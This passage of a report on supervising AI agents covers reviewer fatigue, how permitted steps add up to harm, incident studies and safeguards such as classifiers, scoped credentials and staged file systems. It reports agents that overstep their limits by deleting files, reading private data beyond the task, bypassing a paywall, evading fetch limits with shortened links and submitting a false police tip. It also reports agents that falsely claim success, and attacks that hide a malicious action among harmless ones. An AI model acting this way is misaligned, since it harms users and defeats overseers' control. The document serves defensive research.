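| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
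| The same facts, organised around a stated consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface showed the user's restriction, "summary totals only", in its original wording. Just above the decision buttons, it displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the approved auditor. The interface did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the restriction. The reviewer could check the statement by opening the log entries it was based on.

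Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which lowered unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The further drop to 24.2% with the stated consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The stated consequence may therefore not have changed how many unsafe requests people approved, although they decided somewhat faster with it.

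Reviewers approved cumulative violations more often than local ones under both of the fuller interfaces. With the log, they approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of 40 local ones (25%). With the stated consequence, they approved 22 of 80 (28%) and 7 of 40 (18%). Violations that depended on a chain of several steps showed no improvement, with 7 of 30 approved under either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a result that passes through several intermediate files. With only 30 decisions per interface, the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

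These results show that people can catch many cumulative violations if someone assembles the evidence for them. The tester study could not have shown this. But half of the requests were violations, so the volunteers had reason to stay suspicious. A programmer who meets one violation in several hundred prompts may stop reading the log before it appears. The consequence statements in the user study were also correct. In practice they would come from the monitor, which missed some violations in its own tests, and a reviewer could believe a confident but wrong statement and approve a violation they would have noticed in a plain log.

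### How reviewing affects the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Their first point is that users must divide their attention between their own goal and judging whether the agent's steps are accurate, safe and consistent with its plan, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. When most decisions are routine, people rely on quick habits and do not easily switch to careful analysis for the one prompt that needs it. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

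The second part extends Bainbridge's point about lost skill to people who use agents. A programmer who has not written a database migration for a year may read the agent's migration carefully and still miss a mistake in it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If a developer trains models using user approval as a sign of success, tired reviewers reinforce whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. The models then produce more of these, which leaves later reviewers with less information for judging the agent's actions.

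The evidence for the three parts is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study fits the claim about attention. The evidence for loss of skill comes from studies of other uses of AI and from developers' own reports. The training loop is presented as a risk but not demonstrated. The difference between tiredness and lost skill matters in practice because a break can restore a reviewer's attention but not lost knowledge.

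Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They partly agree that better logs and explanations would solve the problem, but argue that explanations can be wrong or can lead people to accept the agent's view, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Hossain and colleagues found that better evidence helped considerably, but a session of 12 decisions cannot show whether the benefit would last through a working day.

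### Review as a limited budget

If attention runs out, sending more steps to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was:

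*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer tires sooner.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
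| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the safest setting was to send some actions to the reviewer but not all. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a threshold that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. The same attack failed when the threshold sent only 26%.

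Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The reviewer in the model is perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early on. Whether reviewing less is safer with real people depends on how well the software chooses which steps to send. Suppose a run produces 100 prompts, harmful steps are spread evenly among them, and a person catches 17% of the harmful steps in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest. Reviewing everything catches 11% of the harmful steps. If the software sends only 50 prompts and lets the other steps run, the person catches 17% of the harmful steps in those 50, which is an improvement only if they contain more than about 65% of all the harmful steps. Choosing steps by their individual risk could meet that condition for local violations and fail badly for cumulative ones,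 whose individual steps look safe.

Reviewers' time is limited, as well as their attention. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, deciding on all of them would take about 3.3 hours with the plainest prompt and 6.6 hours with a prompt that stated the consequence. The slower interface helps reviewers most, but the volunteers also rated it as considerably more demanding.

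The amount to review is growing faster than the number of reviewers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents at the company were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools reduce how much employees have to read, but make their oversight depend on what the tools show.

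### Stated and actual autonomy

An organisation can require approval for every step and still have an agent that acts almost alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks and similar firms, takes account of this when assigning autonomy levels. At level T2, an agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every material action. A loan agent at this level might collect an applicant's credit history and fill in the application, but pause for approval before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

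Under this framework, the loan agent is at T2 only if its actions require approval and reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes editing or rejecting what it proposes. If the logs consistently show reflexive approval, the agent is at T3, even if its settings require approval. The level can therefore rise without anyone changing the software. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a user who approves every prompt without reading it has in effect moved the agent from level 5 to about level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person.

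Reviewers' own accounts are a poor guide to which autonomy level applies. Participants in Yan's study reported similarly high control under all three designs, including the one in which the most overreach got through. In the trial with data analysts, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

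Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at approval times and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. They also suggest occasionally planting incorrect but harmless actions, intercepting them before they run, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors are better evidence, since a high approval rate could mean the agent is doing good work. But a test made up only of violations visible in a single step would overstate how well the firm's reviewers control what the agent does over a whole task.

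## How often does harm come from the sequence, not from one bad step?

A series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden outcome, but measuring how often this happens requires records of what agents did. Researchers and companies published several collections of such records in 2026. None of them separates harm caused by a single step from harm caused by a combination of steps, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the case descriptions.

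A useful test is to imagine the harmful step as the first step of a session. If it would have done the same damage there, the sequence did not cause the harm. Such a step is a local violation if the call itself shows the breach, and has a hidden effect if it does not, as when an ordinary-looking installation command runs a script that steals a password. The harm is cumulative only if the damage depended on earlier steps. Hidden effects are easy to mistake for cumulative harm because a rule that checks only the command misses both.

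### 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

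Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing any damage. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Where the reports made the outcome clear, 40% of the harm could not be fully reversed. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

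The researchers then looked for causes across all 290 reports, and could give one report several.

| Cause | Reports |
| :--- | :--- |
| A guardrail failed, such as a command filter or sandbox | 147 |
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| Actions ran without a prompt because of automatic approval | 80 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
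| The approval prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |

The counts add up to 595, or about two causes per report. Cumulative harm is not among the causes, and many of the examples clearly involve a single step. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the unescaped symbol stands for that directory. Another, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

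Hidden effects are common in the collection. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Better information about that one command would solve the problem, and a record of earlier steps might add nothing. In 52 of the 147 guardrail failures, a filter judged a command by its text and not by what it did to the files. Including the 31 uninformative prompts gives between 52 and 83 reports, depending on the overlap, or 18% to 29% of the total. The range is rough because some of the 52 concern a forbidden effect that the agent could reach with a different command.

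The 80 reports with automatic approval are poor evidence about per-step permission, because the users had switched the prompts off.

Session length mattered most clearly in 28 reports where the user's instruction had dropped out of the model's context. When a conversation grows too long, the harness shortens it, and an instruction given at the start can be lost. An agent told never to touch a folder may then delete it in the third hour. The sequence explains why the agent proposed the deletion, but the deletion is a single step that breaks the instruction, and a deny rule for that folder would block it at any point.

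Other reports are harder to classify. One Cursor user turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The harm came from one bad step if the agent used a single command, but if it removed files a few at a time, each deletion might have looked like part of the clean-up.

The shares in the table do not apply to agents in general. People report sudden, visible losses more readily than gradual ones, which may have no single moment to complain about. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether or when the affected user noticed, 10% were noticed only later and 8% were never noticed by the user and became public through security researchers. The study also covers only files, not refunds, purchases or messages, where totals matter most. Cumulative harm is therefore probably rarer in this collection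 than in real use, but the data do not show by how much.

### Drift beyond what the task needs

An experiment can avoid the bias of public reports by giving every agent the same tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 simulated tasks that an agent could finish within its authority, but where it would meet a tempting shortcut outside it. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer and supplies the contact record. A compliant agent writes the email from that record, while a drifting agent also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox for material, though no attacker has told it to.

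The researchers call this a sequence-level failure, but their definition depends on single steps. They write the agent's authority as a boundary *B*, which covers the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. For each step *a*ᵢ, the function φ(*a*ᵢ, *B*) is 1 if the step breaks the boundary and 0 if it does not. A run of *n* steps counts as drift if:

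φ(*a*₁, *B*) + φ(*a*₂, *B*) + … + φ(*a*ₙ, *B*) > 0

At least one step must therefore be a violation by itself. If the harm comes only from the steps combined, every φ is 0, so the sum is 0 and the run counts as clean. The scoring software also checked each step separately, comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls for that task.

The sequence influences what the agent attempts, because the result of a permitted call contains some detail that makes a forbidden call seem a natural next step. Agents collected too much data mostly between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and went beyond the scope of the task mostly between 60% and 80%.

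The team tested 13 models, five of which appear below.

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift | Runs that completed it without drift |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

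Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Llama-4-Maverick looks safe mainly because it got little done. The drift was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without drifting.

These rates are high partly by design. The automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had drifted, and half of those runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the highest rate. A human auditor who checked 20 finished tasks also judged the compliant route feasible in only 70% of them. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use.

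The result suggests that permission rules are risky when they ignore the task. A general rule that lets an agent read customer records would allow most of this over-collection. To catch it, a check would need to take into account what this particular email required, but for many of these violations it would not need a record of the agent's earlier actions.

### What users complain about

Accumulation is easier to find in complaints about wasted time and money. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases where it lacked the ability. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the team sorted them into 23 categories. In a sample of 95 human-labeled posts,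 the model was usually right when it reported a failure (precision 0.95) but missed about a third of the failures (recall 0.66).

The last column below classifies eight of the categories by whether the harm is local or cumulative. Mittal and colleagues did not classify them this way.

| What the agent did | Failures | Share | Likely kind |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% | Cumulative |
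| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% | Mostly local |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% | Unclear |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% | Partly cumulative |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% | Mostly local |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% | Mostly local |
| Exposed information | 163 | 2.5% | Unclear |
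| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% | Mostly local |

The two categories about time and resources account for 1,620 failures, or 24%. In one post, an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. No single attempt did harm, but the user may have paid for all of them. Some of the 603 cases of excessive use could come from one expensive choice, so the 24% may not all be cumulative.

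This is the best evidence that accumulation is a common experience, though most of what accumulates is cost. A limit on spending or on the number of steps would stop that without the need to interpret the steps. A leaked document assembled from harmless pieces is much harder to prevent, and it might be counted under "exposed information", or not counted at all if the user never found out.

The team also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five categories. Of the 17 asked about agents that run without making progress, 11 had experienced it, compared with 1 of the 14 asked about exposed information. Participants judged exposed information and bypassed security controls the most serious failures, with both scoring over 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the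 23 categories.

A category's share of the Reddit posts was almost unrelated to the share of survey participants who had experienced it (correlation 0.03). The 24% is therefore a share of posts, and the share in real use could be quite different.

### Anthropic's October cases

Companies that run agents can examine complete logs instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups cases from the company's own tests and internal work into four categories. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

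**Exploiting a software flaw.** Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server. If nobody had authorised it to do so, that step alone was a violation, whatever came before it, although a command filter might not recognise it.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". All the harm came from one submission, not from the sequence, so a step can be harmful on its own even when the rules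 permit it.

In one category of cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic's summary is not detailed enough to show whether the problem was one bad step or the sequence. If Claude used a token it had no right to use, that step was a violation by itself. If the site gave tokens to every visitor, requesting a token and making a query could each look acceptable, and only the combination would get around the fee.

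Such details are important in a case that became public later in October. Anthropic told the news site Axios that Claude had requested a token without being asked to and used it to query a dashboard whose contents normally cost money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). The data were total vote counts from the US state of Georgia. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the office of Georgia's secretary of state said the information was available free on its public data site. If the office is right, it is unclear what boundary the model crossed.

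Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A shortened address does not show where it leads, so this is best described as a hidden effect. A check on the final destination could enforce the limit without a record of earlier steps.

At least two of the four categories therefore involve a step that was harmful or out of bounds by itself, and none clearly requires a cumulative explanation. This is only weak evidence that cumulative harm is rare, because Anthropic was reporting unintended actions. A search of logs for bad actions would miss harm from a run in which each action was acceptable by itself.

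### Sorting the cases

The table puts these cases beside the failures of real agents described earlier.

| Case | Kind | Reason |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| PocketOS's production database | Local | One call deleted it |
| Commands run through a software flaw | Local | The access itself was out of bounds |
| False police tip | Local, but no written rule forbade it | One submission did the harm |
| Customer records read for an email | Local, for a check that knows the task | The task did not need them |
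| Routine command that runs a harmful script | Hidden effect | The prompt does not show what the script does |
| Shortened links | Hidden effect | The address does not show its destination |
| Grigorev's database | Cumulative | Unpacking the archive changed what the command deleted |
| Files reportedly overwritten by Gemini CLI | Cumulative | The folder was missing, so each move replaced the last file |
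| Agents running without progress | Cumulative | The cost lies in the total |
| Data behind a token or fee | Not sortable | It depends on who could use the token |
| Most of the 290 file reports | Not sortable | The published categories describe causes, not sequences |

Counting the table's rows would be misleading because some represent one event and others hundreds. The table does show that cumulative harm has happened outside constructed examples. Both cumulative cases of lost data came from changed circumstances. The table includes no confirmed loss from the pattern in the invoice example. Researchers have demonstrated that pattern against many products, but their demonstrations do not show how often it happens.

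### What would give a rate?

A rate of harm needs a denominator, the number of runs in which the harm could have occurred, and the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for break-ins by its models. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, found the same four and nothing else as serious. The rate was about one in 47,000 in the first scan and one in 120 million in the wider search. Neither rate can be used to predict what would happen in an office or a software company, because the incidents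 all came from one partner's misconfigured tests, and the wider search included many transcripts of other kinds of work.

The rate can be far higher when it is calculated over a narrower set of runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An action was unsanctioned if it went beyond the intended scope of the test, so this count is also based on individual steps.

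The quickest improvement would be to recode the 158 confirmed incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Two people could judge whether the last step in each incident would have done the same damage at the start of a session. That would give the share of reported file damage that depended on earlier steps, but not how often such damage occurs per session. The result would also carry all the biases of public reports.

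To estimate this rate, researchers would need a random sample of complete trajectories from ordinary use, including sessions nobody complained about. Each record would need to include the user's request, the permissions in force, every call and its result, and what happened afterwards. Reviewers would judge each step by itself and the outcome as a whole, preferably without knowing each other's answers. A session would count as cumulative harm if every step passed but the outcome failed. Spera's count of joint dependencies cannot replace this because it did not measure harm.

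The outcome can be judged a failure only against a written policy, such as the daily limit on refunds. The records would also need to include approvals and times, which the recorded attacks studied by Kekatos and colleagues mostly lacked.

The sample would also have to be large. If one session in 10,000 ended in cumulative harm, a random sample of 30,000 sessions would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case, and finding a hundred cases would take about a million sessions. People cannot read that many, so software would have to select sessions for review. Anthropic's wider search could start with visible signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, but cumulative harm has no single such sign. The software would therefore have to compare totals with limits and trace private data into outgoing messages. Reviewers would also need to read some of the sessions it did not select,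 to estimate how many cases it missed.

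## What can be added to permission for single steps?

Developers can guard against permitted steps adding up to harm without knowing how often this happens. They can add automated review of each step in context, permissions limited to the task, a way for the user to undo file changes, and approval of whole plans or finished work. These differ in how well they deal with combination, accumulation and changed circumstances.

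### Automated review in context

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. It then runs most read-only actions and edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups) and the proposed call. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls so that an attacker's text cannot reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. In the company's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it received both.

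The review has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model processes the same input again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share the review missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

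Because the classifier receives earlier calls, it is a stateful check and can catch some combinations. If an agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier can check the script as well as the command that runs it. In the invoice example, it would receive both the instruction "summary totals only" and the command that copied the raw rows, so it could block the message to the auditor. If an existing program had produced the file, the classifier would have less evidence, because it would not receive that program's output.

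The classifier handles a few kinds of changed circumstances. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result. The default rules also block `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's database. But Grigorev had agreed to the command, and his agreement might have cleared the block. The classifier also would not have received any output showing what the command would now destroy.

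Accumulation gets the least attention. The default rules describe kinds of action but set no limits on totals. A user can state a limit in the conversation, and the classifier rereads it at every check, but the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold, but a deny rule cannot keep a running total of, for example, refunds.

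When repeated blocks return a session to manual approval, auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for paid testers. But when Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

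### Stating the limits of the task

A checker can apply only the limits it has been given. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old experiment files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. In one task, the agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output.

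The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the project, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the added sentence | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the added sentence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
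| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those in the first test because the checkers decided again. A stronger checker model did not consistently help. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and few users would describe a task's limits so exactly.

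The service that carries out a request can also enforce the scope, whatever the agent and its harness decide. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this with paired replay. Suppose an agent has to summarise `report.txt`, but hidden text tells it to delete the file. The test records the agent's next request and submits it several times with different credentials, restoring the service to the same state before each submission. A broad credential identifies the agent without limiting its actions, while a scoped one lists the actions and resources the task needs. Since only the credential changes, any difference in the outcome comes from it.

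Across 128 scenarios, five small models chose 2,054 out-of-scope actions after reading hostile text. The service carried out 1,649 of them with broad credentials and none with scoped credentials, which also blocked no permitted requests. Hagverdiyev points out that zero is the expected result when a service correctly enforces scoped credentials. The scopes were also supplied in advance, so the test does not show how well a company could write them.

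Scoped credentials prevent a combination of actions only if the task can be done without one of them, and the invoice task needs them all. A fixed list of permitted actions also doesn't limit how often an agent repeats an action. In an earlier trial, an agent made a legitimate payment twice while staying within its scope.

### Permissions that follow the task's progress

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, describe a system that also keeps track of what the agent has already done. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. Before the agent reads anything from the workspace, a language model turns the request into a contract with four parts:

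- **May:** the permitted tools and targets, and a budget for how many times the agent may use them.
- **Must:** the required steps, called obligations, and their order.
- **Bind:** where important details have to come from. Here the recipient must come from the workspace search.
- **Verify:** what has to be true after a step before it counts as done.

Ordinary code checks the contract for consistency and then enforces it. An action with outside effects runs only if it fits a current obligation, takes its details from the right source and stays within the budget. Approval covers one exact call, so a repeated call needs a new decision.

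With TraceGrant, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 9.6% without a defence. On another benchmark, none of 400 succeeded, compared with 85%. When there was no attack, TraceGrant reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 85.3% to 80.7%. Liao and colleagues also submitted 82 improper calls directly to the checks, including repeated actions and steps taken out of order, and TraceGrant rejected them all. When they kept the contract but turned off the checks on each call, 88.6% went through, including every repeated action.

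Attackers who knew the design succeeded in two of 100 attempts. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had put their own account number. The number came from the right file, so it satisfied the contract. In the other, the contract for changing a rent payment specified the source of the amount but not the source of the recipient's account number, so the attacker's account number in the landlord's notice passed without a check.

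TraceGrant's budgets address effects that add up within a task. But each contract comes from one request, so it would not by itself enforce a daily limit on refunds that 60 customers request separately. TraceGrant's source rules address combinations of actions in which an outsider's text changes a recipient or an amount. They might not catch the invoice leak, where the tool, recipient and file name are all correct, because TraceGrant leaves the confidentiality of a message's content to other safeguards. For the database conversion, a contract could require proof that the new copy is complete before the agent deletes the backup.

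Sometimes the steps before an action matter as much as the action itself. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studies customer service agents that must follow a company's procedures. For example, an agent that repairs a phone connection should diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm the result. Many of these steps are only conversation or lookups, so a check on account changes may never run.

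PolicyGuide turns the company's policy into a workflow with prerequisites. Each time the customer replies, a second model compares the conversation with the workflow, finds the first unfinished step and prompts the agent to do it. Separate code records the position in the workflow, so progress does not depend on the agent's memory. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

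| Safeguard | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| Check before each account change | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The check before each change read the whole conversation but barely helped in telecom, where over half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps. The retail differences are too small to be statistically significant.

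PolicyGuide is less strict than TraceGrant. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message and returns an explanation of what is missing, but it allows further attempts until the customer writes again. An agent that ignored the explanation and repeated the call could therefore make the change, which is why Kang and colleagues describe the system as advisory.

### Staging and undo

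Another approach is to let commands run but delay their permanent effects. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying damage by coding agents, works as follows:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent works with the new version as if the change were real.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
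3. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot do this itself.

They tested YoloFS with 11 routine-looking commands that did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The original files would stay safe only until someone committed the changes.

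On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also cut user interactions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. A program answered the prompts, and the projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, so the tests do not show how well people review a large set of changes. In a separate speed test, one software build produced more than 100,000 files to commit, too many for anyone to check one by one.

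Staging handles changed circumstances well. If the customer database and its backup were ordinary files, the faulty conversion and the deletion would both stay provisional, and the user could restore everything. Staging also helps with accumulation, because the final review shows that an agent has deleted 90% of a project even if the agent removed the files a few at a time.

YoloFS cannot undo a sent message or a leaked secret, so it asks before an agent opens sensitive files, by default including those in the user's home directory. That would not stop the invoice leak, since the agent needs to read the invoices. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine, so it would not have protected Grigorev's database on Amazon's servers.

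*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar trial run, in which a command is run in a sandbox and the approving model gets a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file with a comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The report showed the overwritten file, so the approving model blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files safely itself.

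### Plans and finished work

Approving a plan, as in Claude Code's plan mode, lets a person consider several steps together and edit them before the work starts. A plan to read the invoices, copy them to a file and send the file to the auditor would show the risky combination, which three separate prompts do not. Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though not always because they have spotted harm.

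The agent may still depart from the plan. Approving a plan in Claude Code also sets the permission mode, and the agent's later steps go through that mode's usual checks. If the user chooses auto mode, nobody normally sees the steps one by one.

Two experiments suggest that a plan needs outside enforcement. Liao and colleagues gave agents a written plan without TraceGrant's checks. The agents violated the task's requirements in 42.4% of runs and took a step too early in 10.8%. Neither happened under the full system. When there was no attack, agents with only the plan completed slightly more tasks than those under the full system, 84.0% against 80.7%. Kang and colleagues put the telecom workflow in the agent's instructions but removed the second model that tracked progress. The agent made permitted account changes correctly in all four attempts on only 5.3% of tasks, no better than without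 the workflow. With tracking, it did so on 68.4%.

People can also approve the result. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for review in the morning, according to Anthropic. This suits code, which has no effect on customers until someone merges and deploys it. But the reviewer sees only the finished code, and would not learn if the agent had posted a private file online during the night.

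An agent's own report of the result is also unreliable. Before TraceGrant accepts that a task is finished, it compares the required steps with what the tools actually did. In tests with partial or premature completion, it blocked every false claim of success, whereas it accepted them all when the comparison was removed.

### Where the decision remains

The table gives a rough classification. The tests mostly measured attacks or task success and did not sort failures in this way.

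| Addition | When it decides | Combination | Accumulation | Changed circumstances |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Auto mode classifier | Before most commands and network calls | Partly, from earlier calls | No built-in totals | A few known cases |
| Scoped credentials | At each request to a service | Only if the task can do without one ingredient | No | No |
| TraceGrant | Before each action with outside effects | Checks sources, but not all content | Budgets within one task | If the contract requires the right check |
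| PolicyGuide | At each customer message and some account changes | If the workflow covers it | If the workflow covers it | If the workflow covers it |
| YoloFS | On access to restricted files, and at the end | Not once data has left | Shows total file changes | Can reverse file changes |
| Plan approval | Before the work starts | If the plan shows it | If the plan gives amounts | Not after approval |

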